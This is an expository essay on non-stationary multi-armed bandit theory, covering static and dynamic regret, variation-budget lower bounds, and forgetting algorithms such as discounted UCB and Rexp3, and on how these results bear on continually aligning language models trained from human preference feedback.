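# What non-stationary bandit theory implies for continual AI alignment

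## Bandit problems, regret and learning from human feedback

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with different payouts can find out what each one pays only by playing it. The field began with Thompson's 1933 work on drug trials, and websites now use its methods to choose headlines, advertisements and prices. Much of the theory assumes that the machines don't change. Non-stationary bandit theory allows their payouts to change over time and proves how closely a learner can track them.

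Developers of AI systems face what looks like a similar problem. They collect people's judgments of a language model's answers and train the model to give answers that people prefer. But people change their minds and new users arrive, so developers have to keep updating a deployed system if it is to continue acting as people want. This repeated updating is called continual alignment. Bandit theory is an obvious place to look for guidance because it has theorems about tracking a best choice that changes over time using limited feedback, but how much it can help depends on how well the two problems match.

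### The bandit setting

Suppose an assistant can answer each question in one of two styles, brief or detailed. It picks one, and the user either presses thumbs-up or doesn't. The assistant never learns how the user would have responded to the other style. Each style is called an arm, each answered question is a round, and the reward is 1 if the user presses thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. An arm's mean reward is the share of users who would give that style a thumbs-up. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives an example with the same structure, in which a news site picks a headline and counts clicks. The book's basic model has K arms and T rounds, and each arm's rewards always come from the same probability distribution, which the learner does not know.

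Suppose 60% of users approve of brief answers and 70% approve of detailed ones. If an assistant tries each style once, there is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that the brief answer earns a thumbs-up and the detailed one doesn't. An assistant that always uses the style with the best average so far will then give brief answers forever. To avoid this, it has to explore, which means using a style that currently looks worse to find out whether it is. Exploration sacrifices some approvals, so the assistant must balance it against exploitation, which means using the style that currently looks best.

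Slivkins analyses several ways to strike that balance. The crudest of these tries every arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the winner. Successive elimination does better by alternating between the arms and keeping a confidence interval around each arm's average. The intervals narrow as trials accumulate, and once two of them no longer overlap, the learner permanently drops the lower arm. Over T rounds, the crude method loses at most about T^(2/3) approvals compared with using the better style throughout, and successive elimination loses at most about √T. For a million rounds, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000 lost approvals, leaving out constants and logarithms.

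Permanently dropping an arm is safe only because the mean rewards never change. If they do change, the danger depends on what the learner can observe. Under full information, the learner finds out after each round what reward every arm would have given, just as an investor who puts a dollar into one stock can still see the closing prices of all the others. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the reward from its own choice, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) traces the whole trade-off between exploring and exploiting to this restriction. Suppose the assistant has settled on brief answers, which continue to please 60% of users, while approval of detailed answers rises from 40% to 90%. Full information would reveal the change immediately, but under bandit feedback nothing the assistant observes changes. It can discover the improvement only by occasionally trying detailed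 answers again, even though it had good reason to abandon them.

### Static and dynamic regret

Regret is the reward a learner loses against a benchmark, and a great deal turns on which benchmark one picks. Write μₜ(a) for the mean reward of arm a in round t, and aₜ for the arm the learner chooses in that round. Static regret compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight:

static regret = maxₐ Σₜ μₜ(a) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

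Dynamic regret compares it with the best arm in every round:

dynamic regret = Σₜ maxₐ μₜ(a) − Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)

The formulas for static and dynamic regret differ only in whether the maximum is outside or inside the sum. Dynamic regret is always at least as large, as *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes, because its benchmark can switch arms but doesn't have to. The two are equal if the arms' means never change. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) relates both to switching regret, also called tracking regret, whose benchmark can switch arms only a limited number of times.

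Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. For the first 500, 80% of users approve of brief answers and 20% approve of detailed ones. For the last 500, these percentages are reversed. On average, using either style throughout earns 500 approvals, while using the more popular style in each round earns 800.

| Learner | Expected approvals | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 500 | 0 | 300 |
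| Tosses a coin each round | 500 | 0 | 300 |
| Switches to detailed 50 rounds after the flip | 770 | −270 | 30 |

The assistant that never changes has zero static regret, although it fails four users in five throughout the second half. An assistant that picks its style by coin toss has the same static regret. The only learner here that serves users well has negative static regret because it outperforms every fixed choice.

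A longer deployment does not help. With 2,000 questions and a flip in the middle, the stubborn assistant's dynamic regret doubles to 600. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, make the general point that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to T, so low static regret does not guarantee good performance against the dynamic benchmark. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) likewise calls static regret inadequate for designing algorithms for changing environments, after two decades of rich theoretical results on it. Dynamic regret is the natural measure for continual alignment because the goal is to keep up with change.

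A learner does well in the long run if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. No learner can guarantee this if the mean rewards can change without limit, so the theorems cap the total amount of change, for instance with a variation budget. Both formulas also take the sequence of means as given, which assumes that users' tastes would have changed in the same way whatever the assistant did. That is a substantial assumption about a system that talks to people all day.

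### Learning from comparisons

The standard method for fitting a language model to people's wishes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well.

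Some products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, but the common practice in training is to ask which of two answers is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeler prefers the first. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

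To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win the comparison. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's score with some random error and picks the answer whose perceived score is higher. They also assume that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

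The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing. Comparisons therefore show which answer people like better, but not whether they like either one. A thumbs-up gives some evidence of whether they like an answer.

In the last step, the language model trains to maximise its average score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from a reference model, normally the one that came out of the first step. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are reliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO, that does without a separate reward model. The ideal solution to the penalised problem gives each answer its probability under the reference model π₀, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. Turning this around expresses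 the score as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts two scores. Substituting into Bradley–Terry leaves a loss that contains only the language model π itself, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one:

Loss(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ) ]

Minimising it makes preferred answers more likely, relative to the reference model, and rejected answers less so.

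The score r in these formulas depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the date, and the standard form assumes one fixed reward function behind every comparison in the dataset. Lambert traces this assumption to reinforcement learning's origins in control problems, where rewards are stable, and adds that human preferences "constantly drift". Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that such a method gives outdated comparisons the same weight as recent ones and treats a change in preferences as noise in the labels.

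The assistant with two styles shows why that is a mistake. Suppose its developers collect half their comparisons before the flip, when 80% of users pick the brief answer over the detailed one, and half after it, when 20% do. The true difference in scores is about +1.39 in the first period and −1.39 in the second. In the pooled data each style wins half the time, so the fitted difference is zero, as if users were indifferent, which they were not in either period. Because the fitted scores are equal, training leaves the odds between the two styles as they were in the reference model. Ordinary noise would average out as the dataset grew, but ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions would only make this estimate of zero more precise.

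### Matching the two problems

RLHF resembles a bandit problem in that the model receives a prompt, gives a complete answer and gets one score for it, and in the standard setup the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Lambert notes that this single-step structure is sometimes called a bandit problem. The connection predates chatbots. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), researchers who improved translation systems from user feedback treated a whole translated sentence as a single arm, and their algorithms differed little from RLHF. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) explicitly formulates RLHF as a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some information, here the prompt, before it chooses. When the learner offers two options and sees only which one the person preferred, the problem is called a dueling bandit.

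Rafailov and colleagues point out that a dueling bandit receives its labels as it goes along, whereas preference training typically uses a fixed batch collected beforehand. A learner with a fixed batch cannot explore. The bandit comparison becomes apt in continual alignment, where a system in use generates the answers on which its next round of feedback depends.

In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) contrast continual alignment with traditional pipelines, which they describe as a single pass over a static dataset. That description is a little unfair to current practice, since Lambert reports that leading models now go through many rounds of training. But repeating a procedure that assumes fixed preferences does not by itself determine how much weight to give last year's data. Chen and colleagues also point out that continual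 alignment differs from ordinary updating because its target moves, as the notion of good behavior changes and people sometimes contest it. Some recent work does not use ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models directly on users' conversations and uses simulated users to test whether a model can adapt to their preferences over time.

The correspondence on which any transfer of theorems would rest looks like this:

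| Bandit theory | Continual alignment | What the match takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Response, or style of response | The options are few, or alike enough to learn about one from another |
| Reward | Approval | Approval measures what the system should provide |
| Round | Feedback event | Feedback arrives in time to inform the next choice |
| Change in mean rewards | Preference drift | The change would have happened whatever the system did |

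The first row cannot hold literally, because a language model has too many possible answers for any learner to try each one even once. Zeng and colleagues mention a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text. With that vocabulary, an answer of 100 tokens has more than 10^500 possible forms. Theorists therefore assume structure, for example that the reward is a linear function of a limited number of features, so that feedback on one answer carries information about others. Whether real approval has such a structure is an empirical question.

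*Long-term Measurements* (2026) raises a different doubt about the reward row, objecting that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models account only for immediate preferences and not for how those preferences may deteriorate over long periods. A learner could have very low dynamic regret, measured in thumbs-up, even as its users' preferences got worse.

Preference drift, the change over time in which responses people prefer, also covers several processes. Son and colleagues list new information, social influence, cultural trends and changes in who is answering. When different people answer, the average preference moves even though no individual has changed their mind, and a bandit algorithm would respond exactly as if they had. It would also respond the same way if the assistant itself had caused the change, but then the fourth row of the table would no longer hold. The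 question is which rows hold in practice, and how much of the theory still applies where one does not.

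## How closely any learner can follow changing rewards

The variation budget, the usual cap on how far mean rewards can move, comes from Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, who carried it over to bandits a year later. Between one round and the next, find the arm whose mean reward moved furthest and note the distance. The variation budget V is an upper limit on the sum of these distances over all T rounds:

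Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V

The flip in the earlier example, where approval rates of 80% and 20% trade places, uses 0.6 of the budget. When several rates move at once, only the largest move counts, so the two moves of 0.6 don't add up to 1.2. Sixty shifts of one percentage point would use the same amount. The budget doesn't limit the timing or shape of the changes. Besbes and colleagues plot two examples in which the means of two arms trade places in waves. The waves span the whole deployment in one example and only its first third in the other, but both have a variation of 3.

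### The lower bound and its proof

For any learner with K arms, and any V between 1/K and T/K, Besbes and colleagues proved that some sequence of mean rewards within the budget produces dynamic regret of at least

C (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on K, V or T. The bound applies to every rule for turning past feedback into a next choice, including rules that use the value of V. It concerns the worst case, so a learner may do far better on a particular sequence. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, matched the same order with a learner that periodically discards its data, so nobody can raise the bound except by improving the constant.

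The proof uses an environment that is hard for every learner, with the T rounds split into batches of n rounds each. In every batch, one arm has a mean reward of ½ + ε and all the others have ½. The better arm is redrawn uniformly at random at the start of each batch, so nothing the learner found out in one batch helps it in the next.

The gap ε must be small enough that the learner cannot easily distinguish it from noise. If the learner spreads its n rounds evenly, each arm gets n/K trials, and an average over that many trials is typically off by about √(K/n). With ε of about that size, the learner cannot reliably identify the better arm before the batch ends. To make this rigorous, Besbes and colleagues compare the learner's behaviour with what it would do in a blank environment, where every arm has a mean of ½. No arm is better there, so an arm picked at random gets n/K trials on average.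 When ε is this small, rewards in the two environments have nearly the same distribution, so the learner cannot play the better arm much more often than it would play the same arm in the blank environment.

The learner therefore loses ε in a large share of the rounds. That comes to about εn, or √(Kn), per batch, and there are T/n batches, so the total is about T√(K/n). Shorter batches make the total larger. What prevents arbitrarily short ones is the budget, because every redraw can use up ε of it:

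(T/n) × √(K/n) ≤ V

The shortest batch that satisfies this has n = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, and substituting that length into T√(K/n) gives (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

### The loss per round

Dividing by T gives a loss per round of order (KV/T)^(1/3), or (Kv)^(1/3), where v = V/T is the drift rate. Here is what the formulas give for two arms and a million rounds, with constants omitted:

| Variation budget | Batch length in the hard environment | Gap between the arms | Total loss | Loss per round |
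|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 1,400 | 0.0014 |
| V = 1 | 12,600 | 0.013 | 12,600 | 0.013 |
| V = 1,000 | 126 | 0.13 | 126,000 | 0.13 |

The row without change uses the stationary rate √(KT), which the same construction yields with a single batch. A budget of 1 is very little change over a million rounds, enough for one arm to go from universal disapproval to universal approval once. It still raises the loss ninefold when the changes are arranged to do the most damage. In that environment, one style pleases 51.3% of users and the other 50%, and the advantage is reassigned at random every 12,600 answers. A learner that splits its trials evenly will see the better style ahead by about 1.4 standard errors at the end of a batch. That is suggestive, but the advantage is then about to be reassigned.

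These figures are rough. Even without change, the bounds that Wei and Srivastava cite only place the worst-case regret between √(KT)/20 and 49√(KT), a nearly thousandfold range. The formulas are much more useful for showing how the loss scales. It grows with the cube root of the amount of change, so a thousand times as much change increases the loss only tenfold, and halving the loss requires cutting the drift rate to an eighth.

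If rewards don't change, the loss per round is of order √(K/T), so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it tenfold. If the target keeps drifting at a constant rate v, V grows in proportion to T, and the loss per round stays at (Kv)^(1/3). With two arms and a drift rate of one in a million, that is about 0.013 after either a million or a billion rounds. In earlier work on optimization, Besbes and colleagues found that the average loss can vanish if V grows more slowly than T, but not if V grows in proportion to T. Slivkins and Upfal (2008), in *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, studied arms whose means keep changing at random, so they judged a learner by its average loss per step.

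The drift rate is measured per piece of feedback, but people's tastes presumably change over time regardless of how much feedback is collected. Suppose approval rates shift by a total of 0.1 a month and the assistant receives 100,000 ratings a month, so the drift rate is one millionth per rating. With 800,000 ratings a month from the same population, the same shift in tastes gives an eighth of the drift rate and half the loss per answer. A developer can therefore reduce the minimum loss per answer by gathering feedback faster, but not by gathering it for longer at the same rate.

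### Whether better feedback removes the floor

Some of the loss comes from noise in people's judgments, and more reliable raters can reduce only that part. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) separates the regret caused by noise from the regret caused by change. Even with no noise, the worst-case regret is still of order √(KVT) for budgets of at least 1. In the example with V = 1,000, that means a loss of about 0.045 per round instead of 0.13, and this remaining loss comes from checking on unused arms.

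Developers could avoid the loss from exploring by asking people about answers the assistant did not give, but the feedback would still be noisy. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner sees every labelled example and has nothing to explore, yet drift of Δ per step also leaves an error of order Δ^(1/3). *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) reports that this is essentially the best guarantee in the worst case. The cube root comes from a compromise over how much old data to use. Averaging the last n observations leaves an error of about 1/√n from noise and up to nΔ from drift. The two are equal when n is about Δ^(−2/3), and each is then about Δ^(1/3).

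The exponent is better in one of the settings that Besbes and colleagues analysed, where the learner adjusts a continuous quantity and sees a noisy estimate of the slope of its penalty. The penalty curves upward around the best value, so a small error adds little to it, and the loss per round falls to order √v. At a drift rate of one in a million, √v is 0.001. An assistant tuning the length of its answers might be in this position if users barely notice an extra sentence.

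The floor also rises with the number of arms. With a million unrelated arms and a drift rate of one in a million, Kv equals 1 and the floor is as high as the reward itself. The floor can be lower if answers share features, as theorists assume for language models. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) applies the batch construction to rewards that are a weighted sum of d features, where V measures how far the weights move, and obtains a lower bound of order d^(2/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3). At the same drift rate, ten features give a floor of about 0.05 per round, however many answers there are. A thousand features bring it back to 1, so sharing features helps only to the extent that approval depends on a small number of them.

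An assistant may need only a good enough answer, not the best one. In *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) set a threshold and counted only the shortfall below it. If the means never change and at least one arm clears the threshold, a learner can keep its total shortfall below a constant, however long it runs. A single change at an unknown time makes this impossible in general, and the total then grows with the logarithm of T. That is much slower growth than T^(2/3), and the average shortfall still tends to zero. But when the run consists of L periods without change, their lower bound is proportional to L log(T/L). If changes keep arriving at a steady rate, L grows in proportion to T and the average shortfall no longer tends to zero. They identify one exception, in which some arm stays acceptable throughout and no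 acceptable arm ever becomes unacceptable.

### Other measures of change

Variation is one of several ways to quantify change, and the alternatives can rank the same environments quite differently. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and consider four histories:

- *Flip*: approval of brief and detailed answers goes from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, halfway through.
- *Moods*: every ten rounds, both styles lose or regain 20 points together, between 70% and 50% for brief answers and between 50% and 30% for detailed ones.
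- *Near tie*: the styles please 51% and 50% of users, and swap places every ten rounds.
- *Decline*: brief answers stay at 80%, while detailed ones slide evenly from 40% to 10%.

| History | Rounds at which any mean changes | Changes of best arm | Variation | Approvals lost by never leaving the initially best style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Moods | 99 | 0 | 19.8 | 0 |
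| Near tie | 99 | 99 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Decline | 999 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Measured by variation, the shared moods are by far the worst case, although they never affect which style to use. Measured by changes of the best arm, the near tie is the worst, although a learner that ignores all 99 swaps loses five approvals. Counting every change in the means ranks the harmless decline as the worst and the flip as the mildest, although the flip is the only history in which never switching styles loses many approvals.

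In *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) criticise counting all reward changes, because a bad arm that gets worse should not make learning harder. They count only changes of the best arm, S, and achieve regret of order √(KT(S+1)), up to logarithmic factors. Whether S or V gives the better guarantee depends on how the rewards change. With two arms, a million rounds and ten jumps of 0.5 that each change the best arm, the formula with S gives a loss of about 0.005 per round, compared with about 0.02 for the formula with V. The formulas agree in the hard environment from the lower-bound proof, because its budget goes into as many hidden changes of the best arm as possible.

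If the options lie on a scale, one can also measure the total distance the best choice moves, called its path length. Suppose the ideal answer grows from 200 words to 220 in steps of one word. Each step counts as one switch, just as a jump from 200 words to 2,000 would, but the path length is only 20 words. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) gives a lower bound of order √(dT(1+P)) for path length P and d adjustable quantities. When there are no distances between arms, measuring path length amounts to counting switches.

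None of these measures accounts for how predictable the changes are. If users want brief answers by day and detailed ones by night, the best style changes twice a day, but a learner that has noticed the pattern can predict every change. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, use the entropy rate of the best arm, which is roughly how uncertain the next best arm remains for someone who knows all the previous ones. This rate is close to zero when the best arm follows a regular cycle or rarely changes. One of their simulations resembles the shared moods in the table. The rewards of both arms rise and fall together on a timescale of about ten rounds, the difference between them changes about five times more slowly, and the best arm changes only five times in 1,000 rounds. The algorithms they tested were sensitive to how fast the difference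 changed and hardly at all to the shared swings. This matters for approval data because a product outage or a bad week in the news might lower every rating at once.

The shape of the drift also affects regret, but less than might be expected. Forbidding sudden jumps doesn't help, since *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proves the same T^(2/3) bound for means that move continuously. Also forbidding sudden changes of slope reduces the regret to order T^(3/5). *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) extends the analysis to all degrees of smoothness and requires only the gaps between arms to be smooth, so changes shared by all arms can be arbitrarily rough. In Suk's setting, the total drift stays fixed as T grows. If the drift instead continues at the same pace as the deployment lengthens, the same formulas again give a constant loss per round, with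 a different exponent.

Keskin and Zeevi (2015) showed that a seller setting prices can earn substantially more when demand changes in bursts than when it changes smoothly. This is consistent with the previous point because they compared concentrated change with change spread over time, and a burst is easier to notice. A learner can detect a gap of 0.6 between two arms after about six trials of each, whereas a gap of 0.1 takes about 200. An abrupt shift in what users want may therefore reduce total reward less than a slow shift of the same size.

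### When the same data count as changing and unchanging

A more basic objection is that a variation budget may not describe anything in the data. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two arms. The first always pays off with probability 0.8, and the second has a mean that is redrawn before every round, as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second arm's variation is about T/2 over T rounds if its mean is described as jumping between 0 and 1, but zero if the arm is described as a fair coin with a constant mean of 0.5. A learner would receive the same data under either description.

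Dynamic regret is ambiguous in the same way. The learner's best policy is to play the 0.8 arm every round, whether the second arm is a fair coin or has a mean that jumps between 0 and 1. If the mean jumps, dynamic regret compares the learner with an oracle that knows each redraw. The oracle earns 1 in half the rounds and 0.8 in the rest, an average of 0.9, so even the best possible learner has a dynamic regret of 0.1T over T rounds. If the second arm is a fair coin, the same choices give zero dynamic regret.

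Liu and colleagues propose a definition that refers only to rewards. A bandit is stationary if, for any fixed sequence of arms, the joint distribution of the rewards is the same whichever distinct rounds the arms are played in. Their example is stationary by this definition. However, the definition only classifies bandits as stationary or not. It does not measure how much a bandit changes, so it cannot replace V in a lower bound.

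A similar case arises whenever an assistant serves a mixed population. Suppose half of all users always approve of detailed answers, half never do, and users arrive in random order. What the current user wants then changes constantly, while the share of users who approve stays at 50%. An assistant that cannot tell users apart gains nothing from treating each arrival as drift, but one that remembers its users can serve each of them differently. The amount of change thus depends on whose preferences the developer decides to track and on what the assistant can know about its users.

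A learner can lose reward by exploring an option that changes too quickly for the information to be useful. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example in which a player chooses one of two coins to toss each round and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second lands either always heads or always tails, but before each new round there is a 99% chance that a fresh coin replaces it, so what a toss reveals about it is almost always useless by the next round. Thompson sampling, a standard method that plays each arm with the probability that it is currently best, still tosses the second coin almost half the time. It earns at most 75 cents a round on average, compared with 99 cents for a player who always tosses the first coin.

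The objection doesn't refute the lower bound. In the proof's hard environment, the better arm stays the same within a batch but may change between batches, so it matters when one plays, and the environment is also non-stationary by Liu and colleagues' definition. But the objection does affect how to interpret the bound. A loss of 0.13 per round is measured against an oracle, and even the best possible learner would incur a loss of that order. The shortfall is real for the people using the assistant, but it is poor evidence that the assistant learned badly.

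### What the bound assumes about people

Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their total variation cannot exceed T and a variation budget V always exists. But when V is close to T, the worst-case loss is of the same order as the total reward. The budget is meaningful only if the definition of approval and the population are fixed and the drift rate is well below 1/K. The theorem does not show that human preferences drift this slowly. Drift in real populations has to be measured, and a developer cannot determine V from the system's logs, because approval of styles the assistant has stopped using may have changed unobserved.

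The lower bound, like the regret formulas, takes the drift as given. Zhang notes that environments that adapt to the learner would need their own convention for the budget V. If an assistant's answers change what its users like, there may be no single V to put into the formula.

The lower bound applies to continual alignment if bounded drift describes the changes in people's preferences reasonably well and those changes can be as unpredictable as the ones in the proof. It holds for any method of updating on the same feedback, whether developers fit a reward model or train on preferences directly. A better algorithm may improve the constant factor. To get below the bound, developers would need more feedback per unit of change, fewer features that matter, or some regularity in how preferences change.

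## Discounting, sliding windows and restarts

To get near the lower bound, a learner has to stop relying on outdated feedback. Old ratings reduce the noise in an estimate, but they also bias it towards what users used to want. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting, in addition to the one between exploring and exploiting.

### How much old data to keep

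Suppose an assistant estimates how many users currently approve of brief answers by averaging the last w ratings of that style, and approval drifts by at most v per rating. As in supervised learning, noise leaves an error of about 1/√w and drift one of up to vw, so the total is at most about

1/√w + vw

A longer window makes the noise term smaller and the drift term larger. The sum is smallest where its derivative, v − 1/(2w^(3/2)), is zero, which gives

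w = (1/(2v))^(2/3)

| Drift per rating | Best window | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 0.000001 | 6,300 | 0.0126 | 0.0063 | 0.019 |

If drift is a thousand times slower, the best window is a hundred times longer and the error ten times smaller. For thumbs-up ratings, both error terms are about twice as large as necessary, because the standard error of an approval rate is at most 0.5/√w and, under steady drift, the average rating in the window is only w/2 ratings old. Halving both terms halves the error but doesn't change the best window length.

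The window length doesn't have to be exact, since a window half or twice the best length raises the error by less than 15%. Larger mistakes raise it more, especially when the window is too long. At a drift rate of 0.001, a window ten times too long gives about 3.5 times the minimum error, compared with about twice for one ten times too short. A developer with little idea of the drift rate should therefore lean towards a short memory, at least if feedback on every option keeps arriving.

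A window drops each rating at a fixed age. Discounting instead multiplies its weight by a factor γ every round. With γ = 0.99, a rating 100 rounds old counts 37% as much as a new one, and a rating 500 rounds old counts less than 1%. A third method is to discard all past ratings at intervals and start again. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) notes that gradual weighting can work better in practice than restarts when the environment drifts slowly.

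### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

Averaging recent ratings gives the learner an estimate for each arm, but the learner still needs a rule for choosing among them. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) starts from a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms with fewer trials, so an arm can rank high because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it.

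For rewards between 0 and 1, discounted UCB works as follows:

1. Play every arm once.
2. Before each later round, multiply every arm's accumulated reward and its count of trials by γ.
3. Divide each arm's discounted reward by its discounted count N, and add a bonus of 2√(ξ log n / N). Here n is the sum of the counts over all arms, and ξ is a constant a little above ½.
4. Play the arm with the highest total, then add its new reward and one trial to its record.

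The count of an unplayed arm shrinks every round, so its bonus grows until the algorithm tries the arm again. Sliding-window UCB has the same effect, but it gives full weight to the last w rounds and ignores everything earlier. Once the window is full, its bonus is √(ξ log w / N). It has to store the last w choices and rewards, whereas discounted UCB needs only two running totals per arm.

Garivier and Moulines analysed environments where the reward distributions stay constant except for M jumps at unknown times. With a window of w rounds, they found that the expected number of rounds spent on an inferior arm is at most of order

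(T log w)/w + Mw

The T/w part is the regret from exploring repeatedly as old trials drop out of the window. The Mw part is the regret from misleading data, which can affect the learner for up to w rounds after each jump. Setting w = 2√(T log T / M) balances the two and gives regret of order √(MT log T). Discounted UCB achieves √(MT) log T with γ = 1 − ¼√(M/T). For a million rounds and ten jumps, the window is about 2,350 rounds and γ is about 0.9992, an effective memory of about 1,260 rounds. Both settings require knowing T and M in advance, but if jumps arrive at a steady rate, knowing that rate is enough.

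One of their simulations has three arms that pay off with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 over 10,000 rounds, except that the 0.4 arm rises to 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. Plain UCB detects the rise quickly, because it has tried that arm few times and the arm's exploration bonus is still large. After the fall, it takes a very long time to return to the 0.5 arm. If the arm has produced 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, it takes another 8,000 averaging 0.4 to bring its overall average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds are left. Discounted and sliding-window UCB recover much sooner and perform about equally well, although Garivier and Moulines tuned both to the horizon and the number of changes.

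Forgetting increases regret when nothing changes, and they proved that no learner can avoid this trade-off. They compared a stable problem with a version in which an inferior arm becomes the best one for a single stretch at a random time. The product of a learner's regrets in the two problems is at least of order T. Plain UCB's regret in the stable problem is only about log T, so its regret in the altered one must be at least of order T/log T. Leaving out constants, these are about 14 and 72,000 for a million rounds, while the bound would allow a learner with regret of 1,000 in the stable problem to have regret as low as 1,000 in the altered one.

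### Restarting Exp3 on a schedule

Besbes and colleagues take a blunter approach. Their algorithm, Rexp3, runs a standard method called Exp3 for a batch of n rounds, erases everything it has learned and begins again. Exp3 chooses arms at random, with probabilities that depend on a weight for each arm:

1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
2. In each round, spread a share η of the probability evenly over the arms and divide the rest in proportion to their weights.
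3. Draw an arm and observe its reward.
4. Divide the reward by that arm's probability, call the result x, and multiply the arm's weight by e^(ηx/K).
5. After n rounds, go back to step 1.

The division in step 4 corrects for uneven sampling. An arm with a 10% chance of being chosen gets ten times the credit for a thumbs-up, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when the algorithm doesn't try it.

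Within a batch, Exp3 loses at most about √(nK log K) compared with the best fixed arm, even if an adversary sets the rewards. If the means move by a total of Vⱼ during the batch, the best fixed arm trails the current best arm by at most 2Vⱼ in any round. Adding this up over all T/n batches gives a total loss of about

T√(K log K / n) + 2Vn

Dividing the regret bound by T gives the same tradeoff as the window calculation, with one term proportional to 1/√n and another to vn. Besbes and colleagues set n to (K log K)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) and obtain regret of order (VK log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound except for the log K term.

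For two arms and a million rounds, the batch length from the lower-bound proof, which has no logarithm, means restarting about every 12,600 rounds at V = 1 and every 126 rounds at V = 1,000. Including the logarithm shortens these intervals to about 11,150 and 112 rounds. Shorter batches also need more exploration, so the exploration share η rises from 0.9% at V = 1 to 8.5% at V = 1,000.

In simulations with two arms whose means rise and fall in waves, the regret of Rexp3 grew roughly as T^0.70 when the budget stayed at 3, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. When the budget grew in proportion to √T, the prediction was less accurate, at 0.83 compared with a measured 0.92. These runs lasted at most 40,000 rounds.

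Rexp3 needs T and V in advance, whereas some other algorithms detect change as it happens and need neither. The guarantees are also weaker when options share features, as they would have to in a language model. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers first claimed regret of order T^(2/3) for windows, discounting and restarts with linear rewards, but all three proofs had the same gap. The repaired proofs give T^(3/4), which for a million rounds is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). Wang and colleagues simplified the analysis of discounting and improved how the bound depends on the number of features, but it still grows as T^(3/4).

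### Belief inertia

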